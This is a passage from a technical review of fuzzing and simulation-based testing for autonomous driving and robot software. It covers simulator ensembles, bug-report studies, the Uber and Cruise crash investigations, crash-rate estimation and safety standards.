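*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a fuzzer that looks for roads on which a lane-keeping program leaves its lane. During the search, it tests the program on every road in two simulators and favours roads that give similarly bad results in both. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car left its lane in the simulators Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity, so the failure may be due more to the simulators than to the program.

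A failure counted as valid if it happened in all three simulators. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which ran separate searches in two simulators and merged the results, reached 65%.

A failure is more credible if more than one simulator reproduces it, but it still might not happen on a road, because simulators can share the same simplifications. A failure that only one simulator reproduces may still be real, since the others may not model the feature that causes it.

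### Mixing cheap and detailed simulation

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the same researcher, uses disagreement between simulators to save time. It combines a detailed simulator with one that takes less compute, gives the stack the true positions of objects and simplifies the physics.

SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a model to predict when they will give the same pass or fail result for the stack. During the search, it uses the simulator that needs less compute if the predicted probability of a matching result is above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise.

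The two stacks were Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, and the planner FrenetiX. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones, but mostly when the stack passed. The simulator that needs less compute reproduced only 11.3% of the Autoware Mini failures and 25.4% of the FrenetiX ones. Requiring both simulators to agree, as in MultiSim, would therefore have discarded most of the failures.

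The next table gives the average number of failures that the detailed simulator confirmed per search. These failures include near misses, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian. The "predicted results" method skips a simulation when a model predicts the simulation's result with high confidence.

| Scenario | Cheap only | Detailed only | Predicted results | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
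| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini, vehicle cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| FrenetiX, motorway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as detailed simulation alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The paired runs for training took 7.4 hours for Autoware, so SimFusion saves time overall only when the training is used for several searches.

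Most of SimFusion's gain seems to come simply from mixing the simulators, with a smaller improvement from the trained model, which Sorokin and colleagues credit for the gains. In a control experiment, they compared SimFusion with a version that chose between the simulators at random, and SimFusion's advantage was only 22% for FrenetiX. Random choice must therefore have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as detailed simulation alone.

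SimFusion's passes are also much less reliable than its failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one. The stack failed in 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests. Missing these failures is acceptable when a developer wants a list of faults to repair, but not when measuring how often the stack drives safely.

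### Cutting a flaky failure down to size

A developer with a repeatable failure still has to find its cause, and much of a long scenario is irrelevant to it. Delta debugging removes part of the input and runs the rest. If the failure still happens, the removed part was unnecessary. The method repeats this until the failure would no longer happen if anything more were removed.

Flaky failures can mislead a tester who shortens a test by removing parts and checking whether the failure still occurs. Suppose a robot leaves its lane in 30% of runs on a long route, and the first half of the route has no effect on this. If the tester removes the first half and runs the rest once, there is a 70% chance that the robot stays in its lane and the tester wrongly concludes that the first half was needed to cause the failure.

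Valle, Ali and Arrieta therefore run each shortened input several times and check whether the same type of failure occurs about as often as before. This check would be very slow at every step, so their faster version removes parts provisionally and runs the full check only when necessary. Another version looks for calm moments in the original run, such as when few lifts are moving, and tries starting the test from there.

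They tested the methods on software that makes random choices when assigning lifts to passengers, and on a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation. In fuzzing, a shorter failing test would then also need fewer reruns. Driving stacks may be harder to handle, because removing one vehicle can change how all the others move.

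### What a passed or failed test establishes

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that flawed tests are a more basic problem than unreliable simulators. Many tests reject a stack unfairly by creating situations that no car with the same brakes and acceleration could handle. Others accept a stack too easily. For example, if a car reaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive straight through, the test can't distinguish a careful driver from one that ignores traffic lights.

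They also question two assumptions that let testers generalise from one test to others. The first is that a stack that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. A car that merges safely with a lorry 30 metres behind should also manage with the lorry 50 metres behind, but it may choose a different manoeuvre in the easier case and get that wrong. The second is that a car that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if the test started halfway through. Most of the eight open driving programs they tested did not satisfy these assumptions. They conclude that current testing can't give strong enough guarantees and that developers should design stacks to behave more consistently.

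The criticism of unfair tests fits the evidence, since about a third of the collisions that Yang and colleagues inspected were not the stack's fault. The argument about generalising is also convincing. AutoFuzz's developers had described a program that hit a pedestrian when the car ahead drove at 3 metres a second, but not at 2 or 4, so passing two similar scenarios doesn't guarantee passing one that falls between them.

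These objections weaken conclusions from passed tests much more than conclusions from failed ones. A planner that stops forever because of two parked bicycles has a fault, no matter how inconsistently it behaves elsewhere. Making tests fairer can also go too far. Li and colleagues focus on normal operating conditions, in which all other road users obey the traffic rules, but real cars have to cope with drivers who don't.

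### Old stacks and a discontinued simulator

Many of the driving results come from software that developers have since replaced. Most of the Apollo experiments used versions 3.0 to 7.0, often in the discontinued simulator LGSVL. Yang and colleagues had to exclude five of the twelve fuzzers they considered because these depend on LGSVL or Apollo's own simulator. They could include AV-Fuzzer only because other researchers had rewritten it for CARLA, so its low ranking may partly reflect the rewrite.

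A tester can check old failures by rerunning them on a current release. But if a crash from Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL doesn't happen with a newer Apollo in another simulator, the tester can't tell whether the developers fixed the fault or it just doesn't show up in the new simulator. Also running the old version in the new simulator would separate the two explanations, if that version still works there.

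Old failure counts are therefore poor estimates for current stacks, but specific faults can persist across versions. PlanFuzz found the blocked-lane flaw in Apollo 3.0, 5.0 and 6.0, and ROCAS later found a similar needless stop in 7.0. Autoware's planning bugs from 2022 and earlier may matter less to users who select the newer AI planner, but the rule-based planner is still available.

Findings about test methods should stay valid longer than findings about individual bugs, because they depend less on any one bug. AV-Fuzzer tended to find a few types of crash repeatedly in both Apollo 3.5 and 7.0, and scenarios were flaky in both versions of CARLA that Osikowicz and colleagues tested. But CARLA has since begun moving from Unreal Engine 4 to 5, so testers will have to measure its flakiness again.

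## Bug records, crash investigations and the step to a safety judgement

Fuzzers find the kinds of failure that their developers built them to detect. Bug records and crash investigations show what has gone wrong in real projects and on real roads, so they are a useful check on whether fuzzers target the right kinds of failure.

### Interaction bugs in ROS projects

Chen and colleagues examined 1,402 closed reports labelled as bugs from ten ROS projects, including Nav2 and MoveIt 2. They searched the reports for words such as "topic", "callback" and "hardware" and confirmed 364 interaction bugs by hand. These are bugs in how software components interact with each other or with the robot's hardware or surroundings. They then analysed a random third of these bugs (121).

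| Where the interaction failed | Bugs | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Within the software | 83 | Wrong connections between nodes (23), misuse of message definitions (17), poor synchronisation (12), misuse of the ROS executor (11) |
| Between software and hardware | 18 | Poor management of hardware resources (9) |
| Between robot and surroundings | 20 | Faulty collision detection (9) |

Many of the software bugs are simple. For example, a lidar node might publish its scans on a topic called "laser_scan" while the mapping node subscribes to "scan". Each node works on its own, but the mapping node receives no scans. Eight of the 121 bugs were such naming mismatches. A message fuzzer could easily miss them, because it would send its own messages to "scan" and so supply the missing data. A tool that lists topics with a subscriber but no publisher would find them without any fuzzing.

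The 364 bugs make up 26% of the labelled reports. If the sample is representative, about 250 of them, or 18% of the labelled reports, are interaction bugs within the software. This is only a rough guide to how common module conflicts are. The search missed bugs that developers described in other words, and the researchers left out reports without a clear description or a repair. But some of the bugs they counted involve only one node. In one case, Nav2's localisation node freed an old map while another callback in the same node was using it.

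Chen and colleagues could determine the effects of 86 bugs. Only 27 of these crashed the software, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss the other 59 (69%) even if it triggered them all. Eleven kept the robot from starting a task, eight made it do something other than what the user had commanded, and seven kept it from stopping properly. In one of those seven, an error made a robot keep following its last speed command, so it kept moving.

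This supports using behavioural oracles like RoboFuzz's, even though they take weeks of work. Chen and colleagues know of no fuzzer designed for hardware interaction bugs.

### Repairs to Apollo and Autoware

In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) classified 1,331 bug repairs that developers had made to two driving stacks by November 2023, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. They searched 15,099 accepted code changes for words such as "fix" and "error", and kept only repairs that changed a single file. Two people labelled each repair.

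| Kind of repair | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 9.2% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| Flow of data through the software | 11.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Configuration | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Module integration and interaction | 12.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

The percentages are shares of all the labels, because one repair could have several. The study left out repairs that touched more than one file, so it excluded any conflict that developers fixed by changing two modules. The labels also describe what the developers changed, which may differ from what went wrong. The 6.5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of bugs in driving stacks that are module conflicts.

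In one published example, code held signals from perception and an external source. When the perception signals became too old, the code mistakenly deleted the external signals and kept the outdated ones. The researchers labelled the one-line repair an improvement in adapting to the environment, although the failure occurred where data from the two sources met. A fuzzer could have triggered the failure by delaying perception's messages, but nothing would have crashed, so the tester would have needed an oracle that checked which signals the code kept.

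But some of the integration repairs only corrected settings, so the true share of module conflicts could be higher or lower than 6.5%. Excluding larger repairs makes a higher share more likely.

The records also show that developers changed the handling of stops and parking 88 times, almost as often as they changed obstacle avoidance (98 times). Most scenario fuzzers search for collisions, so the needless stops that PlanFuzz looks for deserve more attention than they get.

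### The Uber crash in 2018

The fatal crash in which changing labels erased a pedestrian's movement history happened in March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. Their report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes this sequence:

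| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
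| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Without a tracking history, the software usually treated the woman as standing still. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

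The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was moving at 19.3 metres a second (69 km/h) and had about 22 metres left. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car needed 19.3²/(2 × 7) = 26.6 metres to stop.

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid hard braking after false alarms and to give the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the software only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

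The car, a Volvo, also had its manufacturer's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The engineers set it up this way because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. This avoided a conflict between commands, but the NTSB concluded that it removed a layer of protection.

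Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

A scenario fuzzer such as DriveFuzz could easily have produced the crossing. DriveFuzz adds pedestrians who walk in a straight line regardless of traffic, and its collision oracle would have reported the impact. The changing labels would have been harder to reproduce, because they depended on how a person with a bicycle appeared to the car's lidar. In a simulator with cleaner sensor data, the label might have stayed the same.

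A more reliable method would have been to alter the perception module's messages so that an object moved steadily across the road while its label kept changing. This would have exposed the flaw in the prediction module without a full simulation. The oracle could have been a simple rule that the prediction module must not treat a moving object as stationary just because its label changes.

However, the woman was crossing illegally, so a tester who considered only law-abiding road users would have left this scenario out and might have missed the failure. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

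Ordinary testing had not prevented the crash either, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without delay. In a simulated rerun, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Because Uber had changed several things, the rerun doesn't show which change was decisive.

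The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Fuzzing the software would not have revealed any of these problems.

### The Cruise crash in 2023

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while it tried to pull over.

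The engineering firm Exponent wrote the technical account as part of an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. That report covers Cruise's dealings with the authorities and leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents into one timeline.

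| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car point to a possible collision, which the software does not consider |
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | It commands braking and steering |
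| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a controlled stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Two parts of the stack produced conflicting results about what had happened. The car braked for an unidentified object directly in front of it. A quarter of a second later, its collision detection software registered an impact from the side. The programmed response was to pull over, so the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. One camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

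Wrongly detecting a side impact was a module error. It became a module conflict because the vehicle's response depended on that conclusion alone, although other modules had data that contradicted it. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, but it identified a mapping error that contributed to the decision to move.

It is less clear whether the car should have avoided hitting the woman at all. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2024). Koopman points out that the car had tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, and that braking as soon as she entered its lane would have prevented contact. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, the car would have needed 5.6 metres to stop, about a metre less than the distance available. Both views can be right, because the car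 did not need to predict the first collision to react faster to the second.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2025. Its closing record, *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), places the defect between detecting a collision and responding to it, because the collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car still in the October crash.

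Most of the scenario fuzzers described earlier would have struggled to produce this crash. The simulator would have had to model one car throwing a person in front of another, the person's body under the second car, and the body's effect on that car's sensors and wheels. DriveFuzz's rules against pedestrians who suddenly appear in front of the car would probably have excluded it.

The usual oracles would also have been misleading. A collision oracle would have reported the first impact, but a tester might have dismissed it because the other driver caused it. If the simulation had ended there, nobody would have seen the car move again. An immobility oracle could even have scored the dangerous response higher, since it penalises a car that stays still.

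Testing the response function alone would have been much easier. The tester could have combined a side-impact message with a pedestrian the car had recently lost track of, then checked that the car stays still after a possible collision with a person until someone confirms that moving is safe. But someone has to think of this rule first, and a hazard analysis like the one used with SaFUZZ is a sensible way to look for such rules.

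### Why a count of violations is not a crash rate

A crash rate describes ordinary driving, whereas a fuzzer deliberately chooses situations in which the stack is likely to fail. To estimate how much a fault adds to the crash rate, a developer needs

added crashes per kilometre = f × p,

where f is the number of times the car meets the situation per kilometre and p is the probability that it then crashes. The number of times a fuzzer found the fault does not appear in the formula. Suppose a fuzzer reports two faults:

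| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 200 | 5 |
| The car meets the situation | Once per 10 million km | Once per 1,000 km |
| Probability of a crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Added crashes per km | 0.00000005 | 0.000001 |
| Added crashes in 100 million km | 5 | 100 |

Fault B adds twenty times as many crashes as fault A, although the fuzzer found it only one fortieth as often. A developer who fixed the most frequently found faults first would wrongly start with fault A.

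Neither f nor p comes directly from a fuzzing run. A developer can estimate f from recordings of real traffic, but a situation that occurs once per 10 million kilometres may not appear in them. The share of a fuzzer's runs that fail is a poor estimate of p, because the fuzzer is biased towards the most dangerous versions of each situation.

Conflicts on the road also often end without a crash. Cruise gave NHTSA 1,113 reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in only five of these incidents. The closing record does not give the distance driven, so the five collisions cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

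Road testing alone is too slow to provide these numbers. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that a driving stack would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver.

Simulation can help if the scenarios follow the patterns of real traffic. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns these patterns from recordings of cars following one another. The method then estimates the probability of a crash in stages through subset simulation, which uses the fact that a rare event is often the last of several less rare ones.

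Suppose the gap to the car ahead falls below five metres in one drive out of ten. In a tenth of those drives it falls below two metres, in a tenth of those below half a metre, and in a tenth of those the cars touch. The probability of a crash is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

A thousand ordinary drives would probably contain no crash. But a tester can work in stages, running a thousand drives at each stage and starting them from the drives that reached the previous stage. About a hundred will then reach the next stage, enough for a reasonable estimate. The estimate can be no more accurate than the simulator and the traffic data, and the method becomes harder to use as the number of variables in a scenario grows.

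### From a finding to a safety decision

A developer also has to check whether the failure can happen outside the simulator. PlanFuzz did this with recorded lidar data, and SaFUZZ did it with a real drone.

Both crashes show that legal fault is separate from whether the stack could have done better. A better test than blame is whether a careful driver, or a stack with the same brakes and sensors, could have avoided or reduced the harm.

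Developers need to weight each failure by the harm it is likely to cause, as well as by how often it would happen. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so Uber's car struck with about 15 times the energy it would have had at 16 km/h, the upper limit of impact speed in Volvo's three unavoided collisions. A collision oracle would count either impact as one violation.

A repair can create new dangers. Removing Uber's delay before emergency braking could have caused more needless hard braking. Uber reported no such increase, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so its report is weak evidence about faster roads. Cruise's update raises a similar problem, because a car that stays still after every collision could block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle.

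The retest should therefore include the original failure, close variations of it, and ordinary drives in which the old behaviour was right. If the simulator is flaky, the retest also needs enough repetitions to distinguish a repair from a lucky run.

### Where the results fit in safety standards

Four standards and regulations cover different parts of this process. ISO 21448 addresses harm that a vehicle can cause when nothing in it has broken but its design or sensing is inadequate. Engineers call such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, a term Koopman applies to the Cruise crash. The standard distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones.

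Scenario fuzzing is suited to searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. Once a fuzzer finds one, the developer has to reduce the risk or show that it is acceptable. If a fuzzer finds nothing, unknown hazards may remain.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes fuzz testing among the methods for finding weaknesses in a component. Fuzzing messages and network packets is part of cybersecurity testing because an attacker may deliberately send malformed data. An input that no healthy module would produce can matter for security even if it is irrelevant to ordinary driving.

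UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in countries that apply it. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks and must test whether their protective measures work. Fuzzing results can be part of the evidence for approval, but manufacturers still need the other evidence.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Fuzzing can support a narrow claim, for example that a particular version of a planner doesn't stop for stationary objects outside its lane under the tested conditions. It can also provide evidence against a claim, and one reproducible failure may force a change in the argument or the design. The broader claim that a car is safe enough for the road also needs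 evidence about exposure, severity, maintenance and the people who operate it.

### What one carmaker could use

Song and colleagues compared research on testing with the needs of a large carmaker. Practitioners there proposed 12 questions about testing, and five of the practitioners rated them for importance and urgency. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, were how the design of end-to-end driving systems changes the way engineers should test them, and how to argue that the testing of these systems is complete. The next, at 4.2, was how to establish that a simulation is credible.

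The researchers searched 1,389 papers and selected 17, of which 16 were about creating dangerous scenarios and only one was about completeness. They then presented all the selected papers to 21 practitioners. The practitioners considered one of the methods, AutoFuzz, promising but could not yet use it. Their tools did not support simulation on the scale it needs, and many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives that they could not freely search or change.

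Recordings are a poor starting point for a fuzzer that mutates scenarios. Suppose a recording shows a van braking behind a test car. If the stack under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded van still follows its old path and drives into the car. The camera images also show the road from the original car's position, so they no longer match where the car is. To fuzz the scenario, engineers would first have to rebuild it in a simulator where the van can react and the sensors can produce new data.

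The practitioners also doubted the realism of methods that make tiny changes to individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such changes. They thought a test that put disruptive patterns on pedestrians' clothes was highly relevant, because they had seen clothing colours make their own perception software miss people. They liked tests at the limit of what a car can physically manage, where differences between systems are easiest to see. Several methods combined so many tools that they would have been hard to add to the company's existing process.

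These views come from employees at one company, and the review concentrated on end-to-end systems, so we can't tell from it how many carmakers face the same obstacles. The practitioners also asked for a common way to compare the methods, and Yang and colleagues' comparison of five fuzzers is a step towards one.

Open-source projects can adopt such tools more easily, since researchers can change the whole stack. The Autoware Foundation's *Advancing Software Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are adapting tools from other stacks to Autoware and designing a shared cloud platform for experiments. They tested one tool, which looks for unsafe combinations of settings, on scenarios from Autoware's evaluation service. This work makes fuzzing easier to try, but a carmaker with its own stack would still have to turn its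 recordings into scenarios that a fuzzer can change.
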